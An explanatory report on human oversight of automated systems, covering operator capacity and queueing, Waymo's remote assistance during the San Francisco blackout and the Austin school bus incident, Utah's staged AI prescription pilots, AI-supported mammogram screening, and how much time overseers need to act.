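A robot's neglect time is how long it can work alone before it needs help again, and its interaction time is how long the person spends helping it each time. While one robot works alone, the person can help others, so the number of robots one person can serve is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one for the first robot. If each robot works alone for 10 minutes and each interaction takes 1 minute, one person can serve 11 robots.

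But that person would never have a free moment, and the robots would have to request help exactly in turn. In practice requests overlap, so some robots wait in a queue. The person also needs time to work out what is happening after switching to a different robot. If queueing and switching add a minute to each interaction, the fan-out in the example falls from 11 to 6.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) simulated these delays for uncrewed aircraft. Including them reduced the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of loss of situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, this loss reduced capacity by 36%.

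Fan-out also doesn't measure the quality of the help. In the formula, the last interaction of a shift counts as being just as good as the first.

### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, uses remote assistance agents who answer questions from its cars but do not watch them continuously. A car sends a question when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. The system passes the question to a free agent with the right certification, who answers it or suggests a path. The car decides whether to use the advice, and the agent is then free to take a question from any other car.

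The car's own software controls the steering, braking and speed throughout. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), the agents' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo also has a tool that lets this team move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but has used it only in training.

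The car's software also decides when to ask, so if a car is confident and wrong, no agent sees the problem.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. The ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because some cars are parked or charging and some agents belong to the specialist team.

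A simple illustration shows what 70 agents could handle. Assume that each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time. Waymo says only that a request takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the transmission. Each agent could then clear two requests a minute, and all 70 could clear 140. With 3,000 cars on the road, the agents would reach their limit when each car asked about every 21 minutes:

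3,000 / 140 = 21.4.

Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, or about 40 a minute, so the limit would be roughly 3.5 requests per ride. The real limit could be quite different. It would double if requests took 15 seconds, for example. Waymo also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, which may free some of the agents' time.

### When many machines ask at once

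The 21-minute limit assumes that requests arrive evenly. Call centers use the Erlang C formula to allow for random bunching, and Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to driverless cars. Let N be the number of agents and A the average number of requests being handled at once, which is the number arriving per minute times the minutes each one takes. The chance that a new request has to wait is

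P(wait) = X / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X),

where X = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A).

If 70 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, almost no requests wait when 70 arrive per minute. About 5% wait when 112 arrive per minute, and 29% wait at 126. At 140 per minute, the agents have no spare time and the queue keeps growing.

Even this formula assumes that cars need help independently of one another, which would not hold in an emergency that stopped many at once. In Goodall's example, about 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. But if an emergency stopped the roughly 147,000 vehicles that are on the road in Boston at any moment, the last cars would wait more than half an hour, even with all 19,000 operators on duty to help.

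Waymo's figures can illustrate a smaller emergency. Suppose each of 3,000 cars normally requests help once an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps about 25 of the 70 agents busy. Then a power cut knocks out the traffic lights in one city, and 800 of the cars each need help with a dark light after every two minutes of driving. Those cars would send 400 requests a minute, and the rest of the fleet another 37.

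The agents can still answer only 140 a minute. That leaves about 100 answers a minute for the 800 cars, or one per car every eight minutes. Each car therefore drives for two minutes and stands still for six.

If the surge lasts an hour, demand over the day averages only 66 requests a minute, less than half of what the agents can handle. A company that looked at the daily average would conclude it had plenty of staff. Meeting the peak without long waits would take about 220 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

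When requests are independent, their ups and downs partly cancel, so a large center needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one. They don't cancel when a single event, such as a power cut, affects a large share of the fleet. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed staffing methods for requests that arrive in large batches, and still found remote centers much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. However, each batch in their model comes from one car that asks many people about possible situations ahead, whereas in a power cut the requests come from many cars with the same problem.

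Outside robotaxis, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of a single robot that one operator shared by ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

Another option is for machines to consider the length of the queue before asking for help. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots decide whether to interrupt the operator or deal with a difficulty themselves. This resembles the referral rule with a threshold for referral that rises as the queue gets longer. The approach shortens waits, but a robot that goes ahead alone may fail where a person would have helped.

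### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that a car that makes such a request waits until an agent handles it.

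The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual level. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

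The cars made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of lasting two minutes or more and leaving the car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers. But the company has not said how long the stops lasted, so even a car that drove on by itself may have blocked a street for much longer than two minutes.

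The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), in its *Reply Comments* (2026), counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven incidents involved public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

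The backlog also took up the time of the city's emergency dispatchers, who spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

The surge in requests does not explain all of the problems. Shortly after 2:18 p.m., well before the surge, firefighters heading to the substation had to move a Waymo that was in their way. Dispatchers had also struggled to get a useful response from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025. SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Its figures may also be too low, since city staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars.

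Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. This is probably because empty cars still had to get through the same dark intersections to reach a parking place.

### When stopping is not safe

A fallback is the safe state a system enters when no human answers in time. Stopping is often a good fallback for a laboratory robot. Whether it is a good one for a car depends on where the car stops. A car stopped in a parking space harms nobody, but one stopped in the middle of an intersection can delay an ambulance.

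The industry calls a driverless car's fallback a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's technical standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. Engineers classify Waymo's cars as level 4, which means that within set limits the cars can drive and handle their own failures without a person. Smith says a car that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

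Several companies describe a more demanding fallback. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if no assistant responds, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the agents. In the blackout, however, some cars waited at intersections for late answers. A fallback designed for a lost connection may not start when the connection works but the agents are busy. A time limit on waiting would solve this problem if the car could reach a safe place without the answer.

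A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds use it at once, because they may run out of places to stop. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. A system that handles requests one car at a time could easily fail to detect this. Smith also suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would cause, but offers this as speculation about Waymo.

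### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had introduced internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, the company apologized and said it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems.

Marking the region is the most promising change, because it lets one human decision replace hundreds of confirmations. It also lets cars cross more dark intersections without a person's check. Waymo added these checks out of caution early in its deployment and now considers some of them unnecessary. It may be right, but it has not published a comparison of crossings with and without confirmation.

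The alerts could shorten the delay before people act, which was nearly an hour on December 20. But they cover only traffic signals, and an earthquake or flood could produce a surge of different questions. San Francisco therefore wants companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets, test them in exercises with the city, and share data on where and for how long their cars stop. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the regulator's current rulemaking should address.

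A company can also protect its remote assistants by reducing the number of cars in service before a backlog forms. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another center. Running fewer cars means providing fewer rides, but it reduces the assistants' workload even if each car needs help just as often.

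### The Austin school bus

Remote assistance can also fail when there is no queue. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop in this situation. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off, and there was no crash.

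The car had flagged its uncertainty, stopped and sent the agent the right question. It might have stayed within the law if it had sent no request, or had waited until the stop arms retracted. The NTSB account gives no reason for the agent's wrong answer. The image may have been unclear or out of date, or the agent may have been hurried or influenced by the other cars driving past.

Companies often say that their cars reject unsafe advice. A car can do this if its sensors detect a cyclist in the path that a remote agent suggests. It is much harder when the car requested the advice because its software could not resolve the situation. The machine then follows the person, which is automation bias in reverse.

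The wrong "no" sent the car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. A company could require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop like this one. But two agents looking at the same poor image could easily make the same mistake, as two AI models can, and the extra check would take up time when the center was busy.

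This human error differs from the software fault behind Waymo's December 2025 recall. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, some cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again before its signals were off. Waymo updated the software, but the incidents continued. By January 2026, Austin's school district had counted about two dozen. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, the NTSB later added a March 25 incident to its investigation.

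On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software update had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. It is not known how many of them involved a wrong answer from an agent. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its March account. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

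### The companies' case and the Markey investigation

Waymo's main defense is its safety record. It reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, made a similar argument about school buses, noting that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision. Five human drivers also passed the bus on January 12. But a crash rate doesn't measure the harm from a delayed ambulance, and a good average doesn't show how a fleet will perform in a citywide emergency.

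In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven companies about their remote assistance. His office published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo was the only one with agents abroad, about half of them in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not an American one. Average one-way transmission delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits them.

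Transmission delay seems to matter less when agents advise a car than when they drive it remotely. The research behind Markey's warning about 300 milliseconds concerns remote driving. Waymo's delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 to those abroad, while an agent needs seconds to read and answer a question. Delay matters more for Tesla, whose operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. The agent involved in the Austin error was in Michigan, so an overseas location does not explain it.

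The companies' letters also show different approaches to fatigue. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility gives its assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, but the company measures how accurately and how quickly they answer, which could discourage a careful second look. None of the letters gives an error rate for these arrangements.

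Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars request help with minor matters and resolve most questions without it. It also says that requests per mile have fallen and that publishing the figures would help competitors. The first point is reasonable, since a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one.

But without the request rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 agents are usually idle or close to their limit. The blackout showed that an average would not be enough. A regulator would need to know the highest number of requests per minute, and how long and where the cars waited for answers. Companies could report these figures to the regulator in confidence, which would answer much of the objection about competitors.

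## Cutting the review burden while people keep control

Clinics and hospitals also want to replace repeated checks with fewer human decisions, as Waymo did by marking blacked-out regions. An organization that cuts back on review risks finding out later that nobody can notice a problem or act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

### What control requires

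People who no longer review every output still have control if they can set the system's limits, see when its performance changes, stop it or reverse what it has done, and bring back fuller review.

The limits cover what the system may decide and which cases it has to pass to a person. They are of little use if the vendor can change them on its own. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports health-policy scholar Michelle Mello's warning about "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change an AI system significantly after a customer has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the original version received.

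To see a change in performance, people usually have to check a random sample of the cases that nobody would otherwise review.

Stopping a system prevents further errors but does not undo earlier ones. Reviewing decisions after they take effect is therefore safest where harm develops slowly or is easy to repair, as when a patient can stop using an unsuitable skin cream. It is riskier for decisions to operate, because surgery cannot be undone.

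A company that reduces review can easily lose the ability to restore it, because fuller review requires more staff. Suppose physicians spend three minutes on each of 1,000 prescriptions a week, or 50 hours. Checking a sample of 50 takes two and a half hours. A company that employs only enough physicians for the sample can't return to full review in the week it discovers a fault. It needs a plan to suspend the service or accept fewer patients until it has more reviewers.

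### Utah's prescription pilots

In staged loosening, a person approves every output at first, then reviews less as the system builds a track record. This requires a narrow task, reviewers' verdicts on the system's decisions and a rule for moving to the next stage.

Utah uses this method for AI systems that prescribe medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company for a limited time while it collects evidence. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a year-long pilot in which adults can get acne prescriptions through an app. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

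1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample of prescriptions each week.

The system can only choose among preapproved topical treatments, using photographs of the face and structured clinical data, and it does not treat severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from relying on the suspension of rules for any service outside its approved plan, and all parties must sign any change to that plan.

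The number of patients alone is a weak reason to reduce review, because a system can reach its hundredth patient with a poor record. Utah set minimum rates of agreement with physicians for another company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI's decisions must match theirs more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 afterward, and the required rate rises to more than 99%. After that, a random sample is reviewed each month.

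A weak system can still reach a pass mark by luck, and a strong one can miss it. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 cases, Legion's system can have at most four disagreements. It would pass about 13% of the time if its long-run agreement rate were 97%, and fail about 11% of the time if the rate were 99%.

Agreement with physicians also doesn't prove that a decision was right. A third company, Doctronic, has an AI that renews 191 common medications, and the state has published results from its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When they did not, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. But because only renewals that the first physician had not approved got a second review, that review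 could only raise the agreement rate.

The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a side effect, they might not have known that anything was missing. The state has started an independent review, which could be more informative if the reviewers also contact patients.

Doctronic's AI passed the other 28% of requests to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of these referrals too cautious, or nearly 9% of all requests. The company says it can tune the system to approve more. This would reduce the physicians' workload, but the system would then approve requests it used to refer, and its record on easier cases would be little evidence of how well it handles those. The state's AI office said publicly that it wasn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

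After seven months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician authorizing every renewal. That delay is reassuring, because loosening oversight in stages protects patients only if the state is willing to hold a company back or return it to an earlier stage.

The plan has also met strong opposition. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun, and in April 2026 asked the state to suspend it. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication. If so, the AI's error rate doesn't measure everything that patients lose when a physician no longer reviews their requests.

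In its reply to the medical board, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce says that the AI must pass cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always request a human review. These safeguards protect a patient who suspects a problem, but not one whose condition is getting worse without obvious symptoms.

### What a run without errors proves

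Suppose physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. If each prescription has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of finding no errors in n prescriptions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If no errors are found, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3% after 100 prescriptions and 0.6% after 500. A first stage of 100 prescriptions without an error would therefore be consistent with an error rate that produced 15 wrong prescriptions among the next 500 patients.

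The first stage is also unlikely to be perfect. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At exactly 96%, 100 cases would produce four disagreements on average, and the chance of having no disagreements would be less than 2%. The state will probably have to judge how serious a few disagreements are, which it can't do just by counting them.

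These bounds assume that the physician recognizes every error. If the physician recognizes only half, the upper bound after 100 clean cases is about 6%. Planted errors can show what share of errors the physician catches. The count should start again when developers substantially change the system, since the earlier cases tested a different version.

Weekly samples provide even less certainty. Suppose 1% of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks 50 each week. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is

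1 − 0.99^50 = 39%.

In most weeks, the physician would find no errors in the sample. The physician would have to review 299 prescriptions, or about six weekly samples, to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If the physician recognized only half of the errors, the chance of finding one in a given week would fall to 22%.

Small samples are better at detecting a serious deterioration. Suppose the company returns to daily review whenever a sample of 50 contains at least two errors:

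| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in the sample | Chance of returning to daily review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 5% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 99% | 97% |

If an error rate of 1% is acceptable, this rule would trigger daily review needlessly in four or five weeks a year. A stricter trigger would reduce these interruptions but take longer to detect a real decline.

A sample of this size will not reliably include a severe error that occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions. A company can look for such errors by reviewing every complaint and every unusual case as well as the random sample. It should leave the complaints out when it estimates the overall error rate, because they will contain more errors than ordinary cases.

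### Sorting mammograms by risk

Sorting by risk gives more human attention to cases a machine scores as riskier, much as the referral rule does. It requires a score for each case, a cutoff that people choose and enough readers for the cases above it. The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial.

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, a trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard screening or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on higher-scoring images, marks on suspicious areas.

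In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
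| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. This doesn't mean radiologists saved 44% of their time, because they may spend longer on a suspicious mammogram than on an ordinary one.

Interval cancers are the more important test because nobody knows on the day of screening which cancers the readers missed. Finding more cancers is also not always a benefit. Some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 additional cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. If cutting the second reading had caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, more women should have developed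 symptoms before their next screening.

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that safety did not get much worse, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, since the difference could be due to chance.

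MASAI also makes the result of the British eye-tracking experiment, in which readers missed more of the cancers that AI had left unmarked, less worrying. Radiologists in MASAI may also have missed some cancers because AI hadn't marked them, but the program apparently made up for this by helping them find others. The radiologists saw the marks as well as the scores, so the trial can't separate the effect of sorting from that of the marks.

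A hospital with different equipment might not get the same result. If a new X-ray machine made the program's scores too low, fewer mammograms would go to a second radiologist, and the hospital would get no warning. The hospital could watch for this by tracking the share of mammograms that score 10, which requires no extra readings. It would still need to follow up interval cancers, which takes years.

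PRAIM, a larger study in Germany, examined AI in the routine screening of 463,094 women. Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the program, so the two groups may have differed. The study did not yet have data on interval cancers.

The German program also had a safety net. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the program had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologist judged the mammogram before the alert appeared, and the alert required extra attention only when that judgment differed from the program's rating.

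### Oversight in layers

Even well-chosen individual reviews can fail to reveal a pattern. Twenty radiologists might each catch one extra AI error in a month and find nothing unusual, while someone who looked at all 20 errors together might notice that 18 came from the same scanner.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. Systemic oversight covers many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining the system or changing how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining.

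People at each layer need different information. A radiologist needs the patient's images, while a clinical safety officer needs records of corrections, broken down by scanner, hospital and group of patients. Some problems are visible only across many cases. For example, nobody can tell from one job applicant's score whether a hiring program is unfair to a whole group.

Moving review from single cases to patterns of error saves time because one fix can prevent many future errors. But it doesn't help the patients whose cases revealed the pattern. An organization can safely cut real-time review only where it can tolerate the harm that occurs before it finds and fixes the pattern. It also has to keep collecting corrections. If radiologists stop reviewing a group of scans, the safety officer stops receiving corrections for that group unless someone checks a sample.

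The layers can also fail together if they all rely on the same source. In the Doctronic pilot, physicians review individual renewals, and the company analyzes disagreements and sends the state monthly reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that about three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The disagreements Doctronic reported carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk.

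An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The test gave the office information it could not have obtained from physicians' verdicts on ordinary requests, whether or not that judgment is right.

Dividing the work may also lead everyone to expect someone else to act. A radiologist may assume the safety officer knows about a recurring error, while the safety officer waits for a formal complaint. Each layer needs someone with a clear duty to report problems and someone with the authority to respond.

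### Decisions reserved for people

Another way to reduce review is to let AI do most of the work but reserve certain decisions for people. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, call these decisions "non-delegable junctures". They propose building the process so that it can't continue past such a juncture until a person has made the decision. They argue that relying on a person to notice errors while the system runs is a weak safeguard, because people watch less closely as the system becomes more reliable.

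They work this out for qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. Three decisions stay with people:

- An expert chooses the concepts and background knowledge that the analysis will use.
- A researcher accepts, changes or rejects each category that an AI agent proposes.
- The researchers discuss the finished categories with colleagues or with the people they are studying.

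The software enforces these decisions. The agents can read the approved knowledge but can't change it, and steps that use it will not run unless it carries a person's version stamp. One agent helps develop the categories, and after people have validated them, a separate agent applies them to the text. Each step leaves a record, so an auditor can see which decisions a person made and which rules were in force.

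Lehle and Kaesmayr hold that some steps are adequate only if a person has made the judgment, so the argument for reserving these decisions for people applies even if AI is good at them. An AI might propose the same categories as an expert, but it couldn't take the expert's place in a discussion meant to test whether people understand the categories the same way.

Whether this extends to high-risk systems depends on what makes a decision adequate. It fits the choice of how many missed cancers a screening program should accept in return for fewer false alarms, because the people affected have a claim to make that choice. It fits less well when a radiologist looks for a tumor, because whether the tumor is there doesn't depend on who looks, and a sufficiently accurate machine could judge that adequately.

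A required decision can also become a formality. A researcher who has to accept or reject 200 proposed categories may click "accept" as readily as users of coding agents do, and the record will show only that a person approved. Reserving only a few important decisions for people reduces this risk and avoids bringing back the original workload. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested whether their design improves people's work, and they say each new field would need its own analysis of which decisions to reserve.

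### Automation that follows the operator's workload

The methods described so far set the amount of review in advance or adjust it according to the machine's record. A system can also adjust to the operator, doing more by itself when the operator is overloaded and less when the operator has time.

Such a system works as a control loop. It estimates the person's workload by combining measurements such as heart rate, pupil size and the number of open tasks. If the estimate stays above an upper limit, the machine takes over some tasks. It keeps measuring, and hands the tasks back once the estimate falls below a lower limit. The gap between the limits prevents tasks from passing back and forth every few seconds.

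Some laboratory evidence supports this idea. In a 2007 study with simulated uncrewed aircraft, Wilson and Russell used bodily signals to detect when operators were overloaded. The operators did better when help came at those moments than when it came at random.

A more recent experiment adjusted automation to the situation rather than to measured workload. Salikutluk, Schöpper and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration*, had 50 people play a computer game in which they and a robot sorted office deliveries. Only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could pick up labels, so they had to cooperate. The robot could offer a choice of actions, propose one and ask for confirmation, or switch to a new action and tell the person. Teams did best when the robot adjusted its level of independence to the situation instead of keeping it fixed.

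But a good score for sorting boxes doesn't show that people could oversee the robot. The team earned points for finished work, whereas an overseer may need to slow the work down to catch an error.

A control loop also gives the machine more freedom just when the person can check it least. Suppose an operator has 120 outputs to check in a busy hour, and 2% of them are wrong. If the operator tries to check them all and recognizes only 40% of the errors, an average of 1.44 errors get through. If the machine instead handles 90 outputs without review, the operator has time to check the other 30 properly and recognizes 80% of the errors among them. Now 1.92 errors get through:

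90 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 1.92.

The operator is less stressed and more accurate, but more errors get through overall. The number falls to 0.84 if the machine keeps the cases it is least likely to get wrong, so that only 0.5% of the 90 unreviewed outputs are wrong and the remaining errors are among the 30 the operator reviews. The loop therefore needs a reliable way to rank cases by their likelihood of error, as well as a measurement of workload.

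That ranking may be least reliable when the operator most needs it, because the event that overloads the operator, such as a storm or a power cut, can also produce cases that are new to the machine. Salikutluk and colleagues cite an interview study in which people wanted AI to have less autonomy when the stakes were high. A loop that responds only to workload could give it more autonomy in those situations.

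The workload estimate can be wrong, because bodily signals respond to more than workload. Each change in who does which task also takes attention, because the operator has to keep track of which tasks are theirs. If the system hands a task back without a clear warning, nobody may be doing it.

An organization can avoid some of these risks by making the loop first reduce the operator's other work in ways that don't give the machine more authority. The system could postpone routine messages, fill in forms or call a second operator before it skips any safety check. It could also accept fewer new cases, as Zoox plans to do when its remote assistants are busy.

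The loop can also give work back to people who have too little to do. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants did flight-simulation tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. Some took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes partway through, and afterward they were better at noticing when the automation failed.

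## How much time the overseer has: air traffic, cockpits and targeting

Giving people less to review helps only if they can still act before the harm is done. Someone who checks prescriptions for skin cream may have days, while a pilot or a missile crew may have less than a minute.

### The time condition

A person can prevent a harm only if noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting together take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible:

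t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T.

T starts at the first sign the person could have seen. Gaube and colleagues point out that the delay between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do.

If a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead of a driverless car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour, the car covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. A remote overseer who needs five seconds to respond can't help, however attentive they are, so the car has to brake by itself. The same overseer could easily help if the car had stopped in front of a closed road.

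Overseers need enough time in nearly every case, not just on average. If they take 90 seconds on average but sometimes four minutes, a two-minute limit will be too short for the slower cases.

When people are too slow, designers can sometimes increase T by warning them earlier or by having the machine hold a safe state while it waits. Otherwise protection has to come from limits that people set beforehand, such as a speed limit or a list of forbidden actions. Gaube and colleagues suggest such guardrails for systems of many interacting AI agents, where real-time oversight may be impossible. People still make the decision, but without knowing the details of the case.

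### Air traffic control

Aircraft can't stop in midair, so air traffic controllers have to solve problems while the traffic keeps moving. Gaube and colleagues use air traffic control as a detailed example of how to divide oversight among several people.

Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace. AI tools predict the paths of aircraft, warn of possible collisions and recommend new routes. The controller can accept, change or override a recommendation, and can switch off a tool that seems unreliable and return to manual procedures. A recommended route may solve one conflict and create another, so controllers compare the tools' output with radar, flight records and reports from pilots and ground staff. This helps them notice errors that the tools' output alone would not show.

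Supervisors watch several sectors at once and monitor the controllers' workload as well as the software. They can split a sector between controllers when it gets too busy, or merge neighboring sectors when they are quiet. Merging also spares controllers long periods with little to do.

A controller has to deal with a conflict before the aircraft get too close, while a supervisor can act on traffic forecasts made 20 to 30 minutes ahead. If splitting a sector takes ten minutes, for example, a supervisor who acts on the forecast can finish before the extra aircraft arrive. One who waits until the controller is overloaded will finish ten minutes too late, and handing over aircraft will add to the controller's work in the meantime.

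Engineers and experienced controllers look for patterns of error over weeks or months. Most organizations test software changes in simulation, often for several weeks without an incident, before controllers use them.

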